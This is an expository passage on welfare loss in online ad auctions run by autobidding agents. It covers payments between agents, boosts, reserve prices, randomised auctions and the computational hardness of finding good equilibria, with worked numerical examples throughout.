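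Feng and colleagues base liquid welfare on the advertisers' true preferences, including those never given to the agents, such as valuing each additional click less than the last. When advertisers choose fixed budgets and maximum bids, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, and no better guarantee is possible. Some markets have no such equilibrium. If the advertisers randomise, or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

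The proof is difficult mainly because an advertiser's own budget affects prices. If a rival has a budget of $1, an advertiser needs $9 to get 90% of an impression and $99 to get 99%. But prices rise this steeply only for an advertiser that already has most of the impressions, and such an advertiser contributes a lot to welfare. An advertiser with a small share could buy more without raising prices much. If it doesn't, prices must already be high, and the seller's revenue makes up for the missing welfare, as in the earlier proofs.

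The guarantee still holds if advertisers can set only budgets, but not if they can set only maximum bids, which in this model work like return targets. With only maximum bids, the best possible liquid welfare can exceed the equilibrium level by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. Feng and colleagues explain that budgets protect advertisers from unexpectedly large bills. A platform that replaced budgets with return targets could therefore lose the guarantee.

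### Payments between agents

Agents could also pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user decides in advance what its agent will pay the others after each possible outcome. The agents then learn as usual, counting these payments as part of their profit.

Payments can help the two firms whose agents both push and earn $1 each, when they could both hold back and earn $99 each. Suppose Firm 1 offers Firm 2's agent $1.01 whenever it holds back. Without the payment, pushing earns Firm 2 $1 more than holding back, whatever Firm 1 does, so with the payment its agent learns to hold back. Firm 1's agent still pushes, and Firm 1 makes $98.99. If Firm 2 makes the same offer, both agents hold back, the payments cancel out, and each firm gets $99. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, an equilibrium with payments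 leaves both players at least as well off as they would have been without payments.

In an auction, such deals can also take money from the seller. In the second-price auction from the start, one shop valued an impression at $4 and the other at $3, and the first shop won and paid $3. Suppose the first shop promises the other shop's agent one cent for each bid of zero. It also promises to pay a large sum if its own agent ever bids anything but $4. This second promise costs nothing in the long run, because its agent learns to bid $4. The other agent can't profitably beat that bid, so it learns to bid zero and collect the cent. The first shop makes $3.99 instead of $1, and the seller gets nothing. Total welfare is still $4, so the deal only moves the seller's $3 to the bidding side. The theorem holds for any number of bidders, provided that the two highest values differ.

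In a first-price auction, similar payments also waste some welfare. Suppose two advertisers value an impression at $10 and $5. Without payments, the first wins and pays about $5. Its best simple offer is to pay the other agent $2.50 whenever that agent bids zero, which gives these averages:

| | No payments | $2.50 for each zero bid |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-value advertiser | $5.00 | $5.63 |
| Lower-value advertiser | $0.00 | $2.50 |
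| Seller | $5.00 | $0.98 |
| Total welfare | $10.00 | $9.10 |

Because the rival often bids zero, the first agent lowers its own bids, which makes it worthwhile for the rival to try to win sometimes. The rival wins about 18% of the auctions, and each of those wins wastes $5 of value. Of the $4.02 the seller loses, $3.13 goes to the advertisers and 90 cents is wasted. Under this type of offer, the welfare loss never exceeds 9% of the best possible welfare, and it is largest when one value is about half the other, as here. Simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched the predicted bids and winning rates.

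The advertisers might go beyond this one-sided offer. For two bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues prove that any equilibrium with payments makes both better off and lowers the seller's revenue, but they don't calculate the welfare loss for every such equilibrium. They also note that competition law restricts payments between firms, while the rules for payments between autonomous agents are much less clear.

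### Agencies that bid for several advertisers

Competing advertisers can coordinate without paying each other if they hire the same marketing agency. If one agency bid for both shops in the second-price auction, it could withhold the $3 bid. With an outside bidder at $1, the first shop would pay $1 instead of $3. The same shop would win, so the $2 saving would be a transfer from the seller.

An agency could also prevent a welfare loss. In the A and B market, A's agent took an impression worth $1 to A and $100 to B. An agency serving both could have A bid only its true value, so that B won. That would restore the best allocation, at the seller's expense. The agency would need to compensate A for the $1 of value it gave up. But an agency that alternated between its clients to keep them all happy would lose welfare. For the two shops, alternating would bring in an average of $3.50 per impression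 instead of $4.

There is some evidence that shared agencies lower prices. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) cites Decarolis and Rovigatti, who found that keyword costs were lower after mergers between agencies that represented competing bidders. The review suggests that such effects could be considerable because agencies have been consolidating worldwide, and it lists shared agencies among practices that may raise advertisers' profits at the expense of market efficiency. However, lower keyword costs don't establish a loss of efficiency, since they could also result from a pure transfer or from an agency that stopped its clients from overbidding. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which advertiser won each impression and what that impression was worth to the others.

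## Reducing the loss when the auctioneer can estimate values

An ad platform that runs an advertiser's autobidder already estimates what each impression is worth to that advertiser. It can use these estimates in the auction alongside the bids. For example, it can add a *boost* based on estimated value to each bidder's score before ranking the bids, or use the estimates to set a reserve price (a minimum price for winning).

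Boosts and reserves can both stop the cross-subsidy in the A and B market. There, A got impression 1 for free and spent the $100 of slack on impression 2, which was worth $1 to A and $100 to B. Boosts raise A's price for impression 2, while reserves raise its price for impression 1, which uses up its slack. As before, dividing values by return targets makes every target 1.

### Boosts

In the second-price version that Deng and colleagues proposed in 2021, a bidder's score is its bid plus a boost of c times its value. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the second-highest score minus its own boost. This is the lowest bid that could have won, so the auction stays truthful.

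With c = 1, B's boost for impression 2 is $100 and A's is $1. B bids at least its value of $100, so its score is at least $200. A would have to pay at least $199 to win. Both impressions together are worth only $101 to A, so A has to leave impression 2 to B, and welfare rises from $101 to $200.

The general proof differs from the proof for ordinary second-price auctions in one step. If an impression is worth v to its rightful winner and w to the bidder that wins it, that bidder pays at least (1 + c)v − cw, instead of at least v. As before, W is welfare, S is total payments, and C and M are what the correctly allocated and the misallocated impressions are worth to their rightful winners. L is what the misallocated impressions are worth to the bidders that win them.

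- W = C + L.
- S ≥ (1 + c)M − cL.
- Dividing the second line by 1 + c and adding it to the first gives W + S/(1 + c) ≥ C + M = OPT.
- Since S ≤ W, the price of anarchy is at most (c + 2)/(c + 1).

| c | Price of anarchy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 17% |
| 9 | 1.10 | 9% |

No better bound is possible for this rule. If c = 1 and impression 1 were worth $200 to A, A could pay $199 for impression 2 and still meet its target. Welfare would then be $201 instead of $300.

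Boosts also limit the loss from low bids. If every bid is at least a fraction g of value, the bound is 1 + 1/(c + g). With c = 1, the bound stays below 2 however small g is. This also holds in GSP auctions. Without boosts, GSP auctions have no finite bound when value maximisers set separate bids.

The estimates don't have to be exact, because the proof only requires the difference between two bidders' boosts to be at least c times the difference between their values. For example, if the platform overestimates every bidder's value by $5, the errors cancel out.

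### What boosts do to revenue, and how budgets complicate them

The winner's boost is subtracted from the price it pays, so boosts can reduce the seller's revenue. If A keeps bidding $101 for impression 2 after the platform introduces boosts with c = 1, B pays $101 + $1 − $100 = $2, and revenue falls from $100 to $2. But A now has $100 of slack, so its agent will probably raise its bids, which raises B's price again.

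Deng and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations with search-engine data. Revenue fell when they introduced boosts, but ended above its original level once the agents had adjusted. They warn that revenue would approach zero if c were very large.

Boosts in proportion to value can also backfire when advertisers have budgets, because they keep favouring an advertiser whose winnings are already worth more than its budget. In the paper's alternative, the platform first works out a good allocation. For a single slot, it can then give the planned winner a boost of c times that advertiser's value and give the others no boost. The auction achieves at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the planned allocation's liquid welfare. If the planned allocation has 90% of the best possible liquid welfare and c = 1, the auction is guaranteed at least 60% of the best possible.

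The table shows the simulated changes under VCG rules, after the agents had adjusted.

| c | Welfare, proportional boosts | Revenue, proportional boosts | Welfare, planned boosts | Revenue, planned boosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.83% | +1.44% | +5.99% | +5.58% |
| 0.6 | +2.25% | +1.67% | +7.28% | +6.67% |
| 1.2 | +2.03% | +1.23% | +8.06% | +7.09% |
| 1.5 | +1.78% | +0.91% | +8.20% | +7.08% |

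The planned boosts had the advantage of an auctioneer that knew the best allocation exactly, because the researchers chose that allocation first and then set the budgets to make it optimal. A real platform would have to estimate the best allocation.

### Reserve prices

*Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) studies auctions where each bidder has its own reserve price, which is at least a fraction γ of the impression's value to that bidder but below the full value.

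With γ = 0.8, A has to pay at least $80 for impression 1. Buying impression 2 as well would bring its total payment to at least $180 for impressions worth $101, so A drops impression 2 and B wins it. In this market, any reserve above $1 on impression 1 would have the same effect, as did the third advertiser's $2 bid for impression 1 in the earlier example.

Winners pay at least γC for correctly allocated impressions, whose total value is C, and at least M for misallocated ones, where M is their value to the bidders who should have won them. Total payments S are therefore at least γC + M. Welfare W is at least C, so S + (1 − γ)W ≥ C + M = OPT. Since S ≤ W, we have (2 − γ)W ≥ OPT, so the price of anarchy is at most 2 − γ.

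At γ = 0.8 the bound is 1.2, so the loss is at most 17%. The loss comes close to that limit only if A has a much more valuable impression to exploit. If impression 1 were worth $500 to A, a reserve of $400 would leave $100 of slack, enough to buy impression 2. Welfare would then be $501 instead of $600.

Unlike boosts alone, reserves also guarantee the seller revenue of at least γ times the best possible welfare. In the A and B market, revenue would be at least $160, compared with $100 in the bad equilibrium.

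Unconstrained utility maximisers already bid their values in a truthful auction, so these reserves don't change their bids. The platform can therefore use the same rule in a mixed market without knowing what each agent maximises. In GSP auctions with separate bids, reserves give a bound of 1/γ, or 1.25 at γ = 0.8, because no agent has good reason to bid below its own reserve.

### Combining reserves and boosts

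Errors in the estimates carry over to the boosts. Suppose impression 2 is worth $80 to A and $100 to B, but the platform's estimate for both is $80. The boosts cancel out. If A also wins an impression worth $21 for free, it can pay $100 for impression 2 and stay within its target. If A wins both, welfare is $101 instead of $121.

Balseiro and colleagues prove these bounds for VCG auctions, which include single-slot second-price auctions:

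| Tool | Price of anarchy | At γ = 0.8 | Largest loss at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Reserves | 2 − γ | 1.20 | 17% |
| Boosts | 2 − γ | 1.20 | 17% |
| Both | 2/(1 + γ) | 1.11 | 10% |

For boosts alone, γ is the smallest possible boost-to-value ratio divided by the largest. The figure of 1.2 requires boosts between four and five times each bidder's value. When the platform uses both tools, boosts of 0.8 to 1 times value are enough.

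The two tools complement each other because agents respond to them differently. In simulations with search-engine data and made-up return targets, reserves had no immediate effect on welfare, but welfare rose as agents lowered their multipliers to stay within their targets. Boosts raised welfare at once, but part of the gain disappeared as agents with slack raised their multipliers. A short test would therefore overstate the benefit of boosts and miss the benefit of reserves.

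After the agents had adjusted, the tools closed these shares of the gap between the original welfare and the best possible:

| γ | Reserves | Boosts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 48% | 68% |

These results are little evidence of how well inaccurate estimates work. At γ = 0.3 an estimate could have been anywhere from 30% to 100% of value, but the researchers drew nearly all of them from a narrow range around 65%. The estimates were too low by almost the same proportion for everyone, so they still ranked the bidders almost perfectly. Errors that differ between bidders, as in the example with two estimates of $80, would be a harder test.

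### Reserves in first-price auctions

In first-price auctions, the seller needs to estimate only each impression's value to its rightful winner. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues measure the quality of the reserves by η, the lowest ratio of reserve to that value in any auction. They prove a bound of 2 − η for value maximisers and e/(e − 1 + η) for utility maximisers. If every impression sells, these bounds hold for coarse correlated equilibria, the patterns of play that no-regret agents produce.

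For value maximisers, the proof adds the extra payments from the reserves to the earlier first-price proof. For utility maximisers, the reserve improves the random bid used to prove the bound of 1.58. That bid's multiplier t started at 0 and had density 1/(1 − t). With a reserve, low bids can't win, so t can start at η and keep the same density up to 1 − (1 − η)/e. At η = 0.8, the agent bids between 80% and 93% of its value. By the same argument, the agents together achieve at least 1 − (1 − η)/e of the best possible welfare.

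For markets with both types, Deng and colleagues (2022) give a bound at Nash equilibrium, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a weaker bound that also covers learning agents. The table compares the formulas with and without reserves.

| Agents maximise | Price of anarchy without reserves | With η = 0.8 | Largest loss with η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1.20 | 17% |
| Utility | 1.58 | 1.08 | 7% |
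| Value or utility, at Nash equilibrium | 2.19 | 1.21 | 17% |
| Value or utility, while learning | 2.19 | 1.26 | 21% |

Value maximisers with one multiplier and no budgets don't need this help, because they already lose no welfare in first-price auctions.

### When reserves leave impressions unsold

A reserve that is too high can be worse than no reserve. If the platform overestimates the value of impression 1 and sets a reserve of $110, A can't afford it and nobody else wants it. Welfare is then $100, $1 less than in the bad equilibrium without reserves. Boosts are safer here because a wrong boost may change who wins but never leaves an impression unsold.

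The platform can scale its estimates down. If they are always between 80% and 120% of the true value, dividing them by 1.2 gives reserves between 67% and 100% of value, and the bound for second-price auctions becomes 1.33. But the platform has to know how large its errors can be. If an estimate could occasionally be three times the true value, the platform would have to divide every estimate by three, and the bound would rise to 1.73. Balseiro and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and leave open whether there is a more robust solution.

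Even reserves below value can leave impressions unsold when the bidders are utility maximisers. This can happen when an ad is worth less to the advertiser if the same person also sees another. Suppose one ad would bring an advertiser $2, another would bring $100, and the two together would bring $101. The reserves are $1 and $99. The advertiser makes $1 whether it buys the first ad, the second or both, so it could reasonably buy only the first. Welfare is then $2 instead of $101. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues use an example like this to prove that the loss has no limit in such markets.

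The paper also shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can leave an impression unsold 37% of the time, even when values are additive. In its example, two utility maximisers always bid the same random amount, which is sometimes below the reserve. So the bound for utility maximisers can be no better than 1.58, however accurate the reserve is. This may not matter much in practice, because the paper proves that in a simple repeated auction, a common family of learning algorithms avoids this kind of equilibrium if the agents converge.

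### Trusting the platform with the estimates

Reserves give the platform a financial interest in its own estimates. In the A and B market, any reserve on impression 1 from just above $1 to just below $100 produces the best allocation. But A pays $2 under a reserve of $2 and $99 under a reserve of $99. Welfare is the same in both cases, while the platform earns more from the higher reserve. A's agent is indifferent to the difference in price because it maximises value, but A's owners would presumably prefer to pay less.

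An outside auditor could help by comparing a sample of the platform's estimates with the sales that followed, and by checking that the platform applied the same γ to everyone. Boosts are less open to this abuse because a larger boost lowers the winner's price, but a platform could still use them to favour certain advertisers.

Advertisers may not want to provide accurate data either. If a platform bases reserves on what advertisers say a sale is worth, an advertiser can lower its own reserve by understating that value. Balseiro and colleagues do not analyze this problem and point to research on learning from data that people have an incentive to distort.

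A platform knows less about advertisers that use third-party agents. It may predict their clicks well without knowing their return targets or what a sale is worth to them. In a first-price auction, it could base the reserve on the highest estimated value among the advertisers it knows. If those estimates aren't too high, the reserve won't exceed the highest value overall, so leaving an advertiser out of the calculation can only weaken the guarantee.

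Boosts are riskier when the platform lacks estimates of some bidders' values. Suppose an impression is worth $60 to an advertiser that uses the platform's agent and $100 to one that uses an outside agent. If both bid their values and only the first gets a boost, with c = 1, it wins by a score of $120 to $100 and pays $40. The boost causes a welfare loss of $40 and favours the platform's own customer. A platform could avoid this by using boosts only where it can estimate every serious bidder's value, or by giving outside agents a way to report values, although those agents might exaggerate to get larger boosts.

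### Guarantees for individual advertisers

An advertiser can lose a lot from a change that raises total welfare. In the example with advertisers A and B, A gets one impression worth $21 for free and pays $100 for another worth $80 to A and $100 to B, so A's winnings are worth $101. With a reserve of $17 on the first impression, A can no longer afford the second, and B wins it. Total welfare rises from $101 to $121, but A's share falls to $21.

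One reply is that A was never entitled to the second impression, since B values it more. Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues therefore compare what an advertiser wins with what it would get in the best allocation. By this standard, A loses nothing from the reserve. They fix one advertiser's bidding strategy and look for that advertiser's worst result across all outcomes where every advertiser meets its return target.

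In VCG auctions with uniform bidding, an advertiser's guarantee provably improves with its multiplier, the accuracy of the reserves and its size relative to its competitors. A variant of the A and B market shows why. Suppose B wants 100 small impressions, each worth $1 to B and almost nothing to A. A can take them only by using slack from its own impressions, for which it has no competition.

| Value of A's own impressions | Reserves, as a share of value | B's multiplier | Most that B can lose |
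|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | none | 1 | $100 |
| $100 | 80% | 1 | $20 |
| $100 | 80% | 2 | $10 |
| $500 | 80% | 1 | $100 |

Reserves of 80% cut A's slack from $100 to $20. If B doubles its multiplier, each impression costs A twice as much, so A can take only half as many. But if A's own impressions are worth $500, it still has enough slack to take all of B's impressions. Small advertisers that compete with much larger ones therefore have the weakest protection.

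Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues prove that no truthful auction that ignores bidders' identities when ranking bids can give a better individual guarantee than VCG in every market, if both use reserves of the same quality. This holds even if the auction chooses winners partly at random. The result concerns worst cases, so another format could still be better for a particular advertiser. In the paper's simulations, as the estimates became more accurate, more advertisers came close to what they would get in the best allocation.

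### Ads that impose costs on users

*Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* proposes applying multipliers to user costs, which makes it harder for agents to spend their slack on ads that users dislike. Estimated values can also help a platform choose these multipliers. With only one advertiser, the multiplied cost works as a reserve price.

The right multiplier for a single advertiser is the total value of the ads worth showing divided by their total user cost. In the example below, the first two ads are worth showing, so the multiplier is ($12 + $6)/($6 + $4) = 1.8.

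| Ad | Value to advertiser | User cost | Price with multiplier 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $6 | $10.80 |
| 2 | $6 | $4 | $7.20 |
| 3 | $3 | $5 | $9.00 |

If the prices equalled the user costs, a value maximiser would buy all three ads for $15. The ads are worth $21 to it, so welfare would be $6. At the higher prices, it buys only the first two, for $18. That is exactly what they are worth to it, so it has no slack left for the third. Welfare is then $8, the best possible. The agent's bid multiplier also settles at 1.8. Because the auction scales up costs by the same factor as the agent scales up values, an ad wins only if its value is at least its cost.

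A single multiplier for the whole market can fail. Suppose one advertiser has an ad worth $11 with a user cost of $10, and another has an ad worth $101 with a user cost of $100. Each could also buy a bad ad worth 10 cents with a user cost of 90 cents. A multiplier above 1.01 prices the second advertiser's good ad out of the market, but at 1.01 or below, the first advertiser can still afford its bad ad.

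Using separate multipliers for each auction or each advertiser avoids this problem and gives the bounds of 2 and 4 stated earlier. The theorems show that suitable multipliers exist, but a platform would still need good estimates of advertisers' values to find them. It would also have to assign a monetary value to annoying its users, which may be harder to estimate than the value of a sale.

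## Reducing the loss from bids alone, and the limits of doing so

Boosts and reserves need estimates of what each impression is worth. A platform may not have them, for example because an outside company's software turns an advertiser's values into bids. The platform then sees only the bids, and cannot tell whether a high bid comes from the advertiser that values the impression most or from one that is spending slack from other auctions. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) proves that with two bidders, the platform can still improve on the second-price auction's worst case by sometimes letting the lower bidder win.

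### A randomised auction for two bidders

Mehta's auction has a margin α ≥ 1 and a probability p ≤ 1/2. If the higher bid is at least α times the lower one, the higher bidder wins. Otherwise the higher bidder wins with probability 1 − p and the lower bidder with probability p. At α = 1 this is an ordinary second-price auction.

To keep the auction truthful, the platform charges a bidder for each step up in its chance of winning, at the bid where that step happens. If the rival bids r, the steps come at r/α, r and αr, and they add p, 1 − 2p and p to the chance. Winning outright therefore costs

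r · (p/α + 1 − 2p + pα).

Mehta found by search that p = 0.4 is close to the best choice, and the proof then works for α up to about 1.703. Against a rival that bids $100, these settings give:

| Agent's bid | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Below $58.71 | 0% | $0 |
| $58.71 to $100 | 40% | $23.48 |
| $100 to $170.33 | 60% | $43.48 |
| Above $170.33 | 100% | $111.61 |

In the A and B market, A used its $100 of slack from impression 1 to buy impression 2, which is worth $1 to A and $100 to B. Under Mehta's rules, if B bids its value, A must pay $111.61 to win impression 2 outright. A can't afford this because the two impressions together are worth only $101 to it.

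A can still afford a share of impression 2. If it bids $150, it wins 60% of the time and pays $43.48 on average, while B wins 40% and pays $35.23. B could raise its chance to 60% by bidding more than $150, but that would cost $65.23 for a chance worth $60. This is an equilibrium, with an expected welfare of $140.60 out of a possible $200. No equilibrium of this market is worse if both agents use multipliers of at least 1, so the largest loss falls from 49.5% to 30%.

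### Why a chance for the lower bidder helps

An agent that takes an impression from its rightful winner now has to beat that advertiser by a wide margin or share the impression with it. If the rightful winner bids $100, beating it by the full margin costs 11.6% more than that bid, because the top step is $70.33 above the bid and the bottom step is only $41.29 below it. The same slack therefore buys fewer impressions.

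With these settings, the rightful winner loses 40% of the time when its bid is highest by only a little, and payments are lower than in a second-price auction whenever the bids are close. Mehta proves that the gains still outweigh these drawbacks whatever the bidders' values, so the platform doesn't have to tune α and p to the market.

The proof sorts impressions by how the rightful winner's bid compares with its rival's. The spending column gives the minimum the two bidders together pay per dollar of the impression's value to the rightful winner. This minimum relies on the rightful winner bidding at least its value.

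| Rightful winner's bid ÷ rival's bid | Chance that the rightful winner wins | Spending, at least | 0.527 × chance + 0.473 × spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.59 | 0% | $1.116 | 0.527 |
| 0.59 to 1 | 40% | $0.670 | 0.527 |
| 1 to 1.70 | 60% | $0.490 | 0.548 |
| Above 1.70 | 100% | $0 | 0.527 |

Welfare is at least the value that rightful winners get and, because of the return targets, at least total spending. Any weighted average of these two amounts is therefore also a lower bound on welfare. With weights of 0.527 and 0.473, each dollar of the best possible welfare adds at least 52.7 cents to the average, whichever row its impression is in. So the auction achieves at least 52.7% of the best possible welfare, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/0.527, or 1.896.

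A wider margin would raise spending in the top row but lower it in the second row, where the rightful winner narrowly loses. Spending in the two rows is equal at α = 1.703.

The bound is tight. If impression 2 were worth $89.59 to B instead of $100, A could win it outright for exactly $100, which is all of its slack. Welfare would be $101 instead of $189.59, and the ratio approaches 1.896 as impression 2 becomes worthless to A.

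The improvement from 50% to 52.7% is small, and the auction that achieves it can reduce welfare in a market that doesn't have the problem. Suppose two unconstrained utility maximisers value an impression at $100 and $60. They bid those amounts in any truthful auction, and a second-price auction loses no welfare. Mehta's auction gives the impression to the lower bidder 40% of the time, for an average loss of $16. The platform can't tell from the bids alone whether its market has the problem.

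### Charging winners their bids

Liaw and colleagues got a better bound for two bidders in their 2022 paper by combining randomisation with first-price payments. In their *randomised first-price auction*, a bidder's chance of winning rises smoothly with the ratio of its bid to its rival's:

chance = ½ · (1 + ln(ratio)/ln α), for ratios between 1/α and α.

Equal bids give each bidder a 50% chance of winning. At α = 1.4, a bid 20% above the rival's wins 77% of the time, and a bid 40% above it always wins. The winner pays its own bid. The price of anarchy is at most 1.8, so the auction keeps at least 55.6% of the best possible welfare, even if agents set each bid separately.

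Taking an impression outright is now much more expensive. If the winner bid less than 1.4 times the impression's value to the rightful winner, the rightful winner could bid that value and win some of the time. It would never pay more than the impression was worth to it, so it would gain. At equilibrium, an outright winner must therefore pay at least $1.40 per dollar of the rightful winner's value.

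The harder part of the proof concerns shared impressions, because first-price payments give agents a reason to bid low. A slightly higher bid raises an agent's chance of winning but also the price it pays if it wins, so the agent should keep raising its bid as long as the extra chance is worth more than the extra payment. Liaw and colleagues show that an agent that shares an impression at equal bids must therefore bid at least 75% of its value.

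First-price payments are essential to the result. If the auction keeps the same chances of winning at α = 1.4 but charges truthful prices, the price of anarchy is at least 1.98, because an outright win costs only 2% more than the rival's bid. Choosing the best α for truthful prices lowers the figure to about 1.9, roughly the same as in Mehta's auction.

An auction with a better worst case can still do worse in some markets. In the A and B market with α = 1.4, B bids $100 for impression 2. A bids about $124, wins 82% of the time and uses up all its slack. Welfare is about $119, a loss of 40%, compared with 30% at worst in Mehta's auction.

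Liaw and colleagues also simulated markets with made-up values. In two sets of markets, each with 50 impressions and random values, the randomised first-price auction lost less welfare than both the second-price auction and the truthful randomised version when they tuned α well. They then built a market in which randomising could only reduce welfare, with one impression worth 1 to one bidder and 0.9 to the other. At α = 1.4, the lower bidder would win about a third of the time, reducing welfare by 3.4%.

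### Randomising when advertisers have budgets

Randomisation has a larger effect when budgets matter. In the earlier example of ten bidders with $1 budgets and one impression worth $10 to each, any auction with a single certain winner loses 90% of the best liquid welfare.

In their later paper on budgets, Liaw and colleagues study a *quasi-proportional* first-price auction, in which each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to a power of its bid and the winner pays its bid. In the example, all ten bidders can bid $10. Each then wins a tenth of the time, pays $1 on average and gets $1 of value. None of them can afford to bid more, so this is an equilibrium, and no liquid welfare is lost.

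The power determines how much a higher bid helps. If two agents bid $3 and $2, the higher bidder wins 69% of the time at a power of 2 and 99.97% of the time at a power of 20. At a very high power, the auction works like a first-price auction except when bids are almost equal. Liaw and colleagues prove that as the power goes to infinity, the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of bidders with budgets and return targets, even against a benchmark that can split impressions. Without randomisation, the price of anarchy is n, the number of bidders. The budgets have to limit average spending, since an advertiser in the example pays $10 when it wins.

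The randomised first-price auction keeps its bound of 1.8 for two bidders when they have budgets. Uniform bidding, which can perform very badly in ordinary first-price auctions with budgets, improves this bound to 1.5 at α = 7.62. With randomisation, an agent that uses one multiplier for all its bids can raise it a little and win a slightly larger share of every auction, so it doesn't have to choose between winning nothing and exceeding its budget.

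### No deterministic auction does better than 2

Without randomisation, changing the payment rule can't improve the worst case. Liaw and colleagues prove this in the 2022 paper for any auction in which the highest bidder wins, no price falls when a bid rises, and prices grow without limit as the bids rise together.

Suppose an auction charges the winner the average of the two bids. If both bidders bid $100, the price is $100. The proof uses that price to build a bad market:

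1. Impression 1 is worth just over $100 to A and nothing to B.
2. Impression 2 is worth a cent to A and just under $100 to B.
3. A bids a couple of cents for impression 1 and $100 for impression 2, and B bids nothing.

A wins impression 2 for $50, well within its slack. To win it back, B would have to bid and pay more than $100, which is more than the impression is worth to B. Welfare is about $100 instead of $200. The same steps work for any payment rule of this kind, with the values adjusted to fit its prices.

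Liaw and Perlroth (2023), in *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding*, give a stronger version that holds in every market, not just the worst one. For any equilibrium of a second-price auction with uniform bidding, every other deterministic auction has an equilibrium with the same outcome, so no deterministic auction has a better worst equilibrium than the second-price auction. This is consistent with the earlier finding that first-price auctions lose no welfare when agents have return targets and keep to one multiplier, because that gain comes from restricting the agents, and here they can set each bid separately.

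### Why randomisation stops helping with many bidders

Mehta also proves that no truthful auction that treats bidders alike can do better than 2 as the number of bidders grows, randomised or not. The reason is that a random draw has to be fair to everyone who bids about the same amount. Suppose a market has twenty advertisers:

- Ten retailers each have a private impression worth $100 that nobody else wants.
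- Ten specialists each want a different contested impression, also worth $100.
- Each contested impression is worth a few cents to every retailer.

Each specialist bids $100. All ten retailers use very high multipliers and bid slightly more than $100 for every contested impression, so the specialist is the lowest of eleven bidders. An auction that treats bidders alike can't give the specialist a better chance than any higher bidder, so the specialist wins at most 1/11 of the time.

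The retailers share the rest. Each wins about one contested impression on average and pays up to $100 for it, and its private impression covers that payment. A specialist that bid higher would pay more than $100 for each additional impression it could expect to win. Welfare is about $1,091 out of a possible $2,000, or 55%. With two bidders, the rightful winner kept a 40% share of a close contest, but here its share is too small to matter.

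Liaw and colleagues extend the limit to auctions that aren't truthful. They show that some market with 2k bidders has a near-equilibrium that achieves only about (k + 2)/(2k + 2) of the best possible welfare, whatever the auction.

| Bidders | Most that any such auction can guarantee | Price of anarchy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 55% | 1.83 |
| 200 | 50.5% | 1.98 |

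For two bidders, this leaves a wide gap between the limit of 1.33 and the 1.8 that the randomised first-price auction achieves.

For a fixed number of bidders above two, the limit does not rule out an auction that beats 2, but nobody seems to have published one. Mehta wrote in 2022 that the two-bidder proof could be extended to any fixed number, but did not include the extension. Aggarwal and colleagues nonetheless listed the question as open in their 2024 survey, along with the harder question of finding the exact best figure for each number of bidders. In February 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues still described designing a randomised auction that beats 2 in general settings as an open problem.

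Liaw and Perlroth conclude that randomisation and first-price payments are useful when few advertisers compete for each impression, and that a second-price auction is best when many do. As in the A and B market, competition for the private impressions would help more than either. If other bidders made the retailers pay $90 for them, the retailers could afford only a tenth as many contested impressions.

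### Why a platform can't simply choose a good equilibrium

Even a platform that runs every agent has no known method for quickly steering them to a good equilibrium in every second-price market without changing the auction. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is within any fixed factor below 2 of the best equilibrium's. Every equilibrium is already within a factor of 2, so no fast method can guarantee a better factor in every market unless P = NP.

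The proof turns a puzzle into an ad market. The puzzle has many constraints on a set of true-or-false statements, and it is NP-hard to tell whether all of them can be satisfied together or only a small fraction can. In the market, an agent with a high multiplier represents a true statement, and an agent with a low multiplier represents a false one. Each constraint has a separate agent, which has the role of A and its own valuable impression.

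- If the multipliers satisfy the constraint, other agents bid up the price of that impression, and the constraint's agent has no slack left.
- If they don't, it gets the impression cheaply and uses the slack to take another impression from an advertiser that values it more.

With 1,000 constraints and impressions worth $1 each, welfare is about $2,000 if the multipliers satisfy every constraint and little more than $1,000 if they satisfy only a few. Finding the high-welfare equilibrium would therefore solve the puzzle. Finding some equilibrium is easy in these markets, so the only hard part is finding one with high welfare.

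Even with estimated values good enough to set reserve prices at 80% of value or more, it is still NP-hard to get within any factor below 1.11 of the best equilibrium. Looking for good patterns of learning instead of equilibria is also hard. If agents raise their multipliers whenever they have had a lot of slack for a long time, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of multipliers within any factor below about 1.23 of the best one.

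These results concern the hardest markets, which contain long chains of agents whose multipliers depend on each other in contrived ways. In ordinary markets, a platform could well find better equilibria by trial and error, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Whether platforms would want less loss

A platform earns revenue, not welfare, and one can rise while the other falls. The table below shows the seller's revenue under each auction in the A and B market. The second-price row shows the bad equilibrium, and the middle row shows the equilibrium in which A bids $150.

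| Auction | Welfare | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | $101 | $100 |
| Mehta's randomised auction | $141 | $79 |
| Randomised first-price | $119 | $119 |

Mehta's auction produces the most welfare and the least revenue, because A can no longer spend its slack on winning impression 2 outright. In the randomised first-price auction, both agents spend everything their targets allow, so all the welfare becomes revenue. In this market, a platform that cared only about revenue would choose the randomised first-price auction and would prefer the second-price auction to Mehta's.

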